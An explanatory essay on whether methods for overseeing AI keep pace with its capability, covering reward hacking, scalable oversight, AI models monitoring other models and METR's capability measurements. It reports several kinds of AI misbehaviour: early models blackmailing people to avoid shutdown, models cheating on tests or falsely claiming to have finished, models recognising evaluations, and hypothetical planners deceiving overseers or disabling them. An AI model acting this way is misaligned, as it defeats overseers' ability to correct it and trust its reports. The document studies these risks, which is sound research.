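# Can control of AI keep pace with its capability, and does requiring approval of plans help in the meantime?

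## What would it mean for control to keep pace with capability?

Control of artificial intelligence, in the broad sense, is people's ability to get an AI system to do what they want and to stop it when it does not. Capability is what a system can accomplish, whatever its aim. One can rise without the other. A chess program that beats every living player is still fully under its owner's control, because the owner wants it to win, can see whether it won, and can close the program. An AI agent that keeps a company's accounts unattended for a week may be no harder to switch off, but somebody first has to notice that the accounts have gone wrong.

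Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that anyone who uses a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want (quoted in an essay from BBVA OpenMind). In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still gave loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading. Much of the disagreement today is about pace. Some researchers expect methods for directing and checking AI systems to improve about as fast as the systems do, and others expect them to fall behind. One proposed stopgap is advance approval, which lets a system carry out a plan or action only after an overseer accepts it.

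An overseer is a person, group or AI system that judges an AI agent's plans, actions or outputs. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of an AI that races boats. The designers reward it for collecting points, and a human overseer penalises behaviour that looks bad to them. The AI is trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score, called the reward. Over many races, the AI steers the boat more and more towards whatever brought in points.

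In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgements or from a model of those judgements. People might compare pairs of a chatbot's answers and pick the better one in each pair. A second model then learns to predict their picks, and the chatbot trains on that model's scores. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning the reward this way because users often have only an implicit grasp of what they want, which makes it hard to write down.

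Reward hacking is earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it, as when the boat circles one cluster of targets forever and never finishes the race. Amodei, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) listed avoiding reward hacking as one of five practical research problems. Another was "scalable supervision", the problem of supervising a system when the true objective takes too many resources to check often. Human feedback would probably catch the circling boat, but it is still an imperfect indicator of what people want, as BlueDot Impact points out, and a system can exploit the difference.

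The phrase "AI control" also has a narrower technical meaning. Redwood Research's *AI Control* counts an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned, meaning its aims conflict badly with those of the people who use it. Evaluators can test for this by measuring how well a model could subvert the safeguards, without having to determine whether it would. A system could pass that test and still be useless. From here on, "control" has the broad sense, which includes getting the work done.

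### Control as a gap

In the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at UC Berkeley, stated the broad problem more precisely in an essay that survives as Arbital's *Scalable AI control* (Arbital was a wiki with a large collection of writing on AI safety). He starts with the everyday version, getting AI systems to do what we want to the best of their abilities. He then compares how well AI systems can contribute to our values with how well they can pursue other values, and defines the problem of control as making the difference as small as possible.

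Suppose the best systems can manage 90 out of 100 difficult tasks when success is something a computer can score, but only 60 when success means what people care about. If a better generation of systems manages 98 and 62, people are better served than before, but control has got worse because the gap has grown from 30 tasks to 36.

Christiano suggests that control could lag behind capability because engineers may turn out to be especially good at building systems that pursue either an objective defined by their own experience, as in RL, or one with a short explicit description. If human values can't be specified in either way, the best systems will pursue a simple stand-in for them, and the results will depend on how good the stand-in is.

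The comparison makes the definition more demanding than it looks, because a weak system that does exactly as it is told does not solve the problem if someone else can build a powerful one that does not. In *Scalable AI control*, slides from a January 2017 talk, Christiano (2017) turned this idea into an engineering target. The benchmark is whatever AI people would build if they ignored the issue. The target is an aligned version built from the same ingredients, meaning one that tries to do what its operators want. It has to be nearly as efficient as the benchmark and remain so as the ingredients improve. If nobody can manage this, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. Hubinger (2020) applied a similar requirement in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, where two of the four grading criteria concern competitiveness.

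One objection to this measure is that human values may be harder to realise than, say, making paperclips, in which case the gap would never close however obedient the machines were. Christiano concedes this and proposes a narrower comparison. Agents with very different final aims still share many subgoals, such as protecting their own physical security, and he wants to compare performance on those. He thinks this loses little, because in his view most catastrophic scenarios come from AI systems failing to pursue such subgoals effectively on our behalf.

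### The test of scalability

When Christiano wrote, he could see no gap between control and capability in existing systems, so it was unclear what a researcher could usefully do. He proposed testing methods of control by whether they scale. A scalable method continues to work, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. A method fails this test if it will eventually break down, or if it needs a steady supply of new ideas to keep up. In a companion essay, Arbital's *A possible stance for AI control research*, he gives the example of asking users to understand what an agent did and to give reliable feedback afterward, which works now but looks unreliable later.

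Christiano then asks what kind of progress a scalable method must handle. Capability is not one quantity that rises at a steady rate, so calling a method scalable means little without specifying the kind of progress. He would like methods that work for any kind, but in practice he settles for simple and foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers, better optimisation, or richer classes of model that are easier to train.

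For systems that learn from feedback there is a neat way to run the test on paper. Imagine the system getting better and better at maximising its reward, until it picks, every time, the very output that scores highest. If the method of control still works at that limit, it scales. If it falls apart, it was relying on the system being bad at its job. The exercise assumes that RL, broadly understood, stays dominant, and that nobody gets better at designing rewards. Christiano called the first assumption plausible though unlikely and the second implausible. He adopted them to expose the problem of designing rewards, and did not offer them as a forecast. (The first has aged better than he expected, since RL is now a standard stage in the training of leading models.)

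Others have proposed stricter tests. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks the designer to suppose that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome, and to treat any harm that would follow as a bug. Programmers who watch a system for unexpected gains in power, ready to pause it, are assuming that no gain will come faster than they can react. The entry recommends a system that detects its own unvetted gains and pauses until someone has approved their use. Taylor and colleagues (2016) applied a milder version of the rule, judging a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system never discovering some discoverable fact or thinking of some strategy. Christiano's test is easier to apply than the omnipotence test because it requires a view about particular kinds of progress, not about unlimited power.

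It also allows for some extra work. Few techniques carry over to new machines unchanged, and Christiano would be happy with one that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or that took a fixed amount of work for each new problem. He objects to a method that works only if people later have insights nobody has had yet, or do an amount of extra work that is unknown or large compared with the rest of AI research.

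### The party planner and the reward button

Christiano first applies the test to a very simple method of control, in which the user of a reinforcement learner has a button that delivers reward. The user asks for something and presses the button when the learner succeeds. With practice, the learner gets good at understanding requests and satisfying them. Christiano thought this approach would be fine for its time, except that nobody could yet build a learner capable enough to make it worthwhile. Such learners now exist, and RLHF is recognisably a descendant of this method.

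Suppose the learner becomes a world-class party planner, far better than its user. The user reads the plan and decides whether to press, but lacks the skill to tell an excellent plan from one that only looks excellent. Reward therefore goes to plans that look good to the user. This does no harm if those plans are also good, but where looking good and being good differ, training pushes the planner towards looking good, and a better planner gets further in that direction.

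A second fault is that training shapes the learner around the reward signal, so the user's satisfaction matters only as a way of getting the button pressed. Deceiving, manipulating or threatening the user would also get it pressed. A later forum post, *Reward button alignment*, compares such a button to an addictive drug and concludes that a sufficiently capable system would try to seize it.

This is a failure of control on Christiano's definition because the learner would serve its own goals more effectively than it serves the user's. In his comparison, if the learner's own income depended on the party, it would use its full planning ability to make as much money as possible. The user benefits only from the part of that ability they can recognise. Each improvement in planning widens the difference, and the user can either accept worse control or keep doing new work so that control, in his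 phrase, "keeps up".

The planner example should worry anyone who hopes to rely on advance approval, because the user judges the plan before the party happens. Christiano's own attempt at a better arrangement is approval-directed agents, which pick the action they expect their overseer would rate highest after careful thought.

### The driver who cannot be beaten

The other method is imitation. An expert drives a car while instruments record the sensor readings and the expert's actions. A model learns to predict those actions from the readings. The model then drives by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do at each moment. Christiano grants for the sake of argument that the model drives decently.

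As learning improves, a model trained to imitate people copies them more accurately but doesn't surpass them. Human drivers take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, even when they expect the car in front to brake. A faithful imitator waits just as long, though it has no need to. At 30 metres a second, the car travels nine metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. A powerful learner that is given the goal instead (don't crash, keep the ride smooth, get there quickly) and left to find its own way of driving will brake at once. The imitator therefore falls further behind as learning systems improve.

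This story counts as a failure to scale even though nothing alarming happens in it. The method remains controllable but performs worse than the alternatives, so anyone who can do without that control has a reason to switch. The example applies well beyond cars. Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?* that imitation was already a dominant way of training, citing object recognisers, which copy the people who label pictures, and translation systems, which copy translators.

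The safety of imitation is disputed. Its attraction is the apparent guarantee that the machine never does anything you wouldn't do. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano shows how that guarantee can fail, using the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can knock the blocks over exactly as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. Everyone would prefer the slow success, but the person never stacks the blocks that slowly and does knock them over 5% of the time. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the robot's behaviour becomes less probable under the person's habits. It is ln(1/0.05), or about 3, for a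 robot that always fails, and infinite for a robot that ever succeeds slowly.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one of Christiano's, and explain why they think each is wrong. Their claim is compatible with the example of the block-stacking robot, since an imitator can be useless without being deadly. But it doesn't solve the problem of imitators falling behind in capability.

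### Three meanings of keeping pace

The claim that control will keep pace with capability could be read in quite different ways, and the same evidence can support one reading and refute another.

They may mean that control improves automatically. Christiano leaned this way, despite his examples of failure. He guessed that doing nothing would be enough to keep up with the progress that actually occurs, because by the time people were good at building systems that do anything, they would be good at building systems that do what they want. He worked on the problem regardless, and compared himself to an engineer at a car company who keeps thinking about safety features even though the next model will surely have all the reasonable ones. If someone discovered a fully scalable method, control would also improve automatically from then on. This reading is the easiest of the three to test, by holding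 the methods of control fixed, making the system more capable, and checking whether people still get what they asked for.

Or they may mean that control keeps up because researchers keep working on it. That is the position of the user with the reward button, who needs a new fix for every improvement in the planner. This could work for a long time, as it more or less has in computer security. The question then becomes whether useful ideas about control arrive as quickly as capability grows, and only capability growth has anything like a standard measure. Adding researchers helps less if some steps must be done in sequence. Christiano considered this worry and did not think the evidence supported a strong version of it. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes another difficulty, which is finding concrete work to do now that will matter in a world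 radically transformed by AI.

The remaining possibility is that control lags behind capability, but by a margin that other safeguards can cover. Christiano's slides allow for this. If the aligned version cannot match the benchmark, a legal and political problem remains, and its difficulty depends on how close the engineers got. Rules and agreements might be enough to handle a small lag. Even the omnipotence test includes fallbacks. According to its Arbital entry, designers should first assume that every fallback will fail and make the agent harmless anyway, then assume that they did not succeed and add fallbacks, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues recommends layering several approaches to managing risk, according to a summary by IISD, a policy institute. Advance approval is one such safeguard, meant to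 limit harm until better methods of control exist.

Fattahi (2026), who also summarizes the report, describes it as warning that safeguards are not keeping pace with advances in capability. If this is right, it is evidence against the automatic reading, but it does not settle whether research can catch up or whether the lag is small enough to cover. Covering the lag requires some idea of its size, and Fattahi adds that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the tests a less reliable guide to how far behind control has fallen.

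## Why expect oversight to mature as fast as capability, and why doubt it?

The case for expecting oversight to stay close behind capability rests on four arguments rather than on measurements of the lag. An AI system that nobody can direct is of little use, so builders have to learn to direct it as they build it. Checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it, so an overseer can be less skilled than the system it oversees. Each generation of AI can help oversee the next. And progress is gradual, which gives people time to find and fix failures.

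If the premise about usefulness holds in full, ordinary commercial work is enough to produce control, and the other three premises aren't needed. Those three depend on one another. Last year's model can supervise this year's only if checking work is easier than producing it and this year's model isn't too far ahead.

### Useful machines and machines that look useful

Christiano's guess that doing nothing extra would be enough rests on usefulness. He worked on the problem partly in case that guess was wrong, and he didn't consider failure a remote possibility. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

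Experience since then gives the premise some support. Jan Leike, first author of the 2018 proposal to learn rewards from people, now works at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls that most early models with heavy RL training would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers responded by making some example data, RL prompts and synthetic data for the reward models, and this kind of misbehaviour fell to roughly zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

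However, customers who would notice a blackmailing assistant are less likely to notice a fault that makes its work look better than it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. Such a model can still be well worth paying for, since most tasks aren't impossible.

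In the 2021 interview Christiano himself explained how such a situation could last. His example is an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. You can still get a lot of useful work out of them, because doing the job is usually the surest way to a good review. But sometimes faking figures is surer, so they do that. You find out a week later and change the rules so that reviews cover a month. This works, and lengthening the period will work again next time, but the employee still cares only about reviews. After each fix, they can still get away with misconduct that takes longer than the review period to come to light, or that leaves you unable to hold a review at all. An AI system could likewise be badly aligned while being profitable and visibly improving, and its owners would have no obvious moment to stop.

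So the need for AI to be useful encourages better control, but doesn't guarantee that control keeps pace with capability. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) takes roughly this view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, where the graphs show his intuitions rather than data. He thinks more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, but that the improvement doesn't match the higher stakes. Hubinger (2025) holds similar views in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and calls most current models "pretty well aligned".

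### When checking is easier, and when it isn't

Finding a factor of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. If all oversight were like this, the overseer could be far weaker than the system and still catch every mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call tasks like this crisp, meaning that they have clear criteria and experts agree on the right answers. Fuzzy tasks have unclear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Fuzziness alone does little harm. People reliably judge whether a picture contains a bus, though nobody can write down the exact criteria. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement is consistently wrong in one direction. Physicists in the nineteenth century, for example, widely accepted without evidence that light travels through an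 aether, and it took an experiment in 1887 and special relativity in 1905 to overturn the idea.

Deciding whether an AI system is safe is one of these harder tasks. Developers can't observe how a model would behave in the situation they fear, so they study indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much that evidence shows. Approving a plan for a company or a laboratory often calls for similar judgement. Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker overseer reliably judge a stronger system. Leike reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to extend it to hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He is still hopeful, because he expects human researchers to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher.

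Bowkis and colleagues doubt that reading a model's output will be enough to oversee it. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are the ones they tend to miss. Suppose a model makes 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They reject 82 and let 18 through. If training then removes the obvious mistakes, reviewers reject 1 and let 9 through. The model has improved, since half as many mistakes get through, but anyone who judges it by rejections will think it has become 82 times better.

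### Using one generation to watch the next

Perhaps other AI systems can check work that people can't. According to episode 24 of AXRP, OpenAI set up a team in 2023 under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that aimed, within four years, to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Checking could proceed one model at a time. People would first satisfy themselves that one model isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. That model would help gather evidence about its successor, which would do the same for the model after it. If the step from each model to the next is small, the people and models making each assessment should be able to manage it.

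Barak thinks part of this already works. He says models are now too capable for human supervision alone to keep them safe, but their alignment has kept improving because they show little scheming or collusion, which lets people use models to monitor other models. If models did start to scheme, he adds, people would struggle even to measure their alignment.

A monitor that shares a model's blind spots can miss its errors even without colluding with it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far language models share their mistakes. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models often match by chance. Two unrelated models that each get 90% of questions right will both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, halfway between 82% and full agreement, an existing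 measure called error consistency gives them a score of 0.5. The paper refines this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take each model's confidence into account.

The researchers measured how much the mistakes of 130 models overlapped on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. In another experiment, nine models marked free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

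These are correlations, from exam questions and from models now well behind the best, so they don't show that an AI monitor would miss a dangerous plan. The study also found that AI supervision can lift a model above its supervisor. Larger models trained on the labels of smaller supervisors gained 7.4 percentage points on average, although the supervisors had started only 4.1 points ahead. The gains were largest where supervisor and student made different mistakes, so this kind of supervision depends on differences that seem to shrink as models improve.

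Shared mistakes also make evidence from many studies weaker than it looks. Suppose ten studies clear a new model, and each has a one in four chance of clearing a dangerous one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would clear a dangerous model is about one in a million. If all ten rest on one assumption about how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false and all ten fail together, that chance is at least one in 20. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI agents do the research, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods.

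Developers also cannot count on making up for a weak overseer by running more copies of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could work out how to evaluate string theory research.

### Gradual progress, and the test nobody can run

Gradual progress matters because a weak overseer should then fail slightly before it fails badly. Christiano expects progress to be gradual. In 2021 he estimated that human effort was making AI systems about twice as productive each year. Once these systems match people at AI research, they amount to a second research team of the same size, so the next doubling should still take about six months to a year. If so, AI could not go from obscurity to dominance in a week.

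That still leaves little time for oversight to mature. His best guess was one to five years between AI that effectively doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. Suppose AI starts out producing a hundredth as much as people, and its output doubles every year while theirs grows by 2%. AI would take nearly seven years to match people's output, but only about three and a half more to produce ten times as much as they do. OpenAI said in a recent statement that it expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as the previous ones.

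Nate Soares (2022), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that years of gradual progress would do much to prepare people for the systems that follow. He predicts a "sharp left turn", when a system's capabilities start to generalise widely but its alignment doesn't, and safety properties that had held until then break.

The problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes" arises however fast AI advances. People may eventually rely on an AI system to turn down an opportunity to seize control, because no other barrier would reliably stop it. They could test this directly only by giving it a real opportunity, and if it seized control, they couldn't try again. So they have to infer how it will act on dangerous inputs from how it acts on safe ones.

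People can sometimes predict correctly what will happen in a situation they haven't been able to test. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance, and engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that counted. This is harder with AI. Overseers may misjudge a model's behaviour even on safe inputs, and they can't test some inputs at all. For example, nobody can observe how a model behaves after a cure for cancer until there is one. The model's internal workings are opaque, and it may behave well because it recognises a test. Fewer tests are safe as capability grows, because a system that is good enough at manipulation is dangerous even to talk to.

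Carlsmith counters that AI can be tested far more extensively than people can. Researchers can put a model through a million versions of the same temptation at computer speed, which psychologists can't do with a person, and then see how each change in training alters the results. He thinks it may not be very hard to reach a point where people have more reason to trust an AI of roughly human ability than a human to resist such a temptation. Not every flaw in training leads to disaster, since a system that learned to cheat on its tasks might never try to take over. Gradual progress also helps, because each leap is smaller and one success gives evidence about the next. But a model that is hiding its aims would also pass the safe tests.

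### What Alfour and Christiano disagreed about

Christiano and Gabriel Alfour debated many of these arguments on Slack on 11 December 2022. Conjecture, Alfour's AI safety company, published the transcript. Alfour was pessimistic because he saw companies racing, thought alignment was hard in ways that people handle badly, and expected the race to leave people little time to improve.

In discussing racing, Christiano predicted that 5% to 50% of total investment would go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1% to 5%, but worried more about what the money would buy, since funders can't easily tell useful alignment research from the rest. Christiano also expected a delay of three to six months if the danger seemed significant but subtle, and one to two years in his median bad case.

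He blamed this on poor feedback. Ideas such as corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction, are too large and abstract to study whole, and without measurements people are bad at breaking them into parts or agreeing about them. Christiano thought researchers could study the important failures in the laboratory. He was almost certain they could do so for reward hacking. For deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to serve some later aim, he put the chance that they could study it this way above 50%, if the problem arises at all.

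Alfour replied that something would change between the laboratory and the world. Suppose a model starts keeping notes on the internet. Researchers who inspect its internal workings assume that its knowledge is stored inside it, but some of that knowledge is now stored elsewhere. Alfour called such changes phase shifts. Christiano asked how often they happen. He said that models change how they represent information all the time, and that if the shifts are common, researchers can practise on them. If Alfour meant a single shift around the time of catastrophe, Christiano argued, he needed to explain why the two should coincide.

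They also discussed a case close to advance approval, in which an AI planner proposes plans and people judge them with help from an AI supervisor. In Alfour's scenario, the people and the supervisor together can judge plans reaching one day ahead, but the planner learns to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, which the overseers approve. Christiano asked how the planner had learned to do this. In his simplified design, the planner and supervisor are two parts of one model and learn from the same experience. Training rewards the planner for plans that overseers judge good and the supervisor for answers they judge accurate, so whatever teaches the planner to look further ahead should also teach the supervisor. Christiano's own research concerned a narrower danger, that the planner implicitly understands something about a plan that the supervisor doesn't use when answering questions.

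Christiano's answer is good on this point, since "something will change" is no reason to think that supervisors will change less than planners. But his design has a drawback that neither man raised. Two parts of one model differ little or not at all in capability, but if the findings of Goel and colleagues carry over, they are also about as likely as any pair to make the same mistakes.

Alfour and Christiano reached their main disagreement late and ran out of time to resolve it. Alfour feared that a well-aligned model would become part of a larger system of tools, notes and other models, and that this system would drift towards aims nobody chose. Christiano conceded that RLHF and his other technical methods don't help with that, and that a model with pencil and paper could in principle do terrible harm without representing the harm anywhere inside itself. But he compared the drift to the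 effect of writing on human values, and expected AI systems to get better at handling it as fast as it grew. Alfour expected the drift to grow faster than AI systems' ability to handle it.

Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about whether evidence would slow anyone down. Christiano described a demonstration that he thought would persuade the leading companies. In it, an AI works under a weak overseer, behaves well while the overseer can correct it, and disables the overseer once it can, with no failed attempts beforehand. Alfour expected people to respond that this had only happened in a laboratory. A worse possibility is that deceptive alignment can't be studied in advance, and Christiano's own odds allow up to a one-in-two chance of this.

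### Who pays, and who has time to look

Even if researchers find a safer design, developers still have to choose it. Carlsmith considers agents that do their important reasoning in text people can read. They would be easier to oversee, but developers could plausibly reach the same capability faster and more cheaply by letting the reasoning take whatever form works best. His best guess is that readable designs will eventually carry a significant "tax", which grows with the amount of critical thinking that must be readable. If a task costs $1.30 with a readable agent and $1 with an opaque one, buyers who can't see the difference in risk will mostly choose the opaque one.

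The argument from usefulness is weakest for harm that would come late or fall on everybody. Developers have a reason to fix failures that lose them customers, but little reason to pay to prevent this kind of harm. Each developer can also say that if it holds back, someone else will go ahead and do it worse. Christiano thought in 2021 that this excuse would be hard to overcome if critics could offer only a general reason to be scared and no specific remedy.

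The tax may be bearable. Carlsmith thinks some customers will want readable, steerable agents for commercial reasons, and that even a very expensive trusted system would be worth using occasionally as part of a broader approach to alignment. The size of the lag also depends partly on how much effort people choose to make. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". He has put existential risk from misalignment at 7% given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

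Human review is harder to expand than AI output, because more computing power brings more agents but doesn't give reviewers more time. Suppose ten reviewers can each carefully examine 20 pieces of work a day. If agents produce 200 pieces a day, the reviewers can check everything. If that output doubles every year and the number of reviewers stays the same, after five years they can check only about 3% of it. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to come under pressure to hurry, which makes them more likely to miss mistakes in the work they do check.

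Reviewers don't have to see everything, though. In Christiano's scheme, they evaluate a random sample of the planner's decisions, and training on those evaluations shapes the rest. A sample is good for estimating average quality but bad for finding rare disasters. If one decision in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 200 has about a 2% chance of including one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would be scored on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read, but they would have to trust the agents to keep what matters.

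### What observations would count

The premise about usefulness is partly true by definition, since nobody pays for a system that ignores every request. Whether hidden faults decline along with visible ones is an empirical question. To find out, auditors could examine, at great expense, a sample of the work that customers had accepted, and repeat this for successive models. Finding fewer faults each time, without new methods of control, would support the premise. It would count against the premise if complaints fell but the faults found in audits did not.

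Whether work is easier to check than to produce depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that experts can judge and novices can't, so that researchers can score the novices against the experts' verdicts. It would be a good sign if novices with AI help came close to the experts and stayed close as the work grew more sophisticated. Accepting polished wrong answers about as readily as right ones would be a bad sign.

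The same paper suggests testing AI overseers by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team looks for them with an agent's help. The key measure is the share of hidden errors the second team finds when its agent is a generation older than the one that hid them. If that share falls from one generation to the next, older models are becoming less able to oversee newer ones. An early warning would be that different developers' models increasingly make the same mistakes.

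Gradual progress involves two claims, that capability climbs in small steps and that failures also start small. Anyone with a good set of tests can check the first, but the second is harder to establish. A fault that appears in mild form in one model, with a fix that still holds several generations later, would be evidence for it. A fix that worked on every earlier model and then broke without warning would be strong evidence against it. The most informative observation would be a highly capable system turning down a real opportunity to take control, but Carlsmith argues that nobody can safely set up that test.

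## What do measurements say about the pace of oversight?

Capability is easier to measure than oversight. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives human experts and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the humans take. For each AI model, it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success at a task from the time a human needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

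A two-hour horizon therefore measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

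### How fast horizons grow

Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months.

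The choice among these doubling times matters a good deal when judging whether oversight keeps up. In a year, the horizon grows about threefold if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR warns that the tasks behind its 2026 chart can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Lee points out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

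The doubling time seems more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

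Another problem is that measuring capability itself requires some oversight. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to look for reward hacking in its test runs, and several people then review the suspicious runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its time horizon is estimated at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating. The Decoder reports that METR trusts neither figure. METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so obvious, but said that if future models misbehaved much less, it might worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

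METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can usually mark the result. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real research are much shorter. He says OpenAI's own data show that horizons at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

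*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. Two of these tasks bear directly on oversight because they require judgement and have no answer key. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports. If judgement lags behind the ability to produce checkable work, AI overseers will improve more slowly than the AI workers they oversee.

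Capability may also be speeding up for reasons that don't carry over to oversight. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to using AI in the work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. AI assistance could presumably speed up oversight research too, but METR's estimate covers only capability.

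### Oversight as a game between unequal players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure oversight on a scale of its own. They treat it as a game between two AI models, which one side always wins. The Guard is the overseer, and Houdini, typically the more capable model, tries to get past it.

They rate the players with Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. If the Guard has a score of G and Houdini has a score of H, the Guard's chance of winning is

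1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The researchers had many models play one another in both roles, and used the results to give each model one score as a Guard and another as Houdini. If the Guard and Houdini in a game have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of games, and a Guard 400 points ahead wins about 91%.

They then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by another Elo score from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They wanted to learn how much a player's score in the game rises with its general ability.

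Their hypothesis is a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a player is hopeless and small improvements make no difference, like a toddler at chess. Above another level, g₂, the player has mastered the game and further ability is wasted, like a genius at noughts and crosses. Between the two plateaus, the score in the game rises in a straight line:

score = lowest score + α × (general ability − g₁).

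The slope, α, is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point it gains in general ability. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 50 in the game.

They first checked the curve on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, since the opponent must leave the total somewhere from 17 to 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning totals. The researchers asked models to write programs that play the game, then ran the programs against each other. Scores were about equally low for the weakest models, rose with ability after that, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy.

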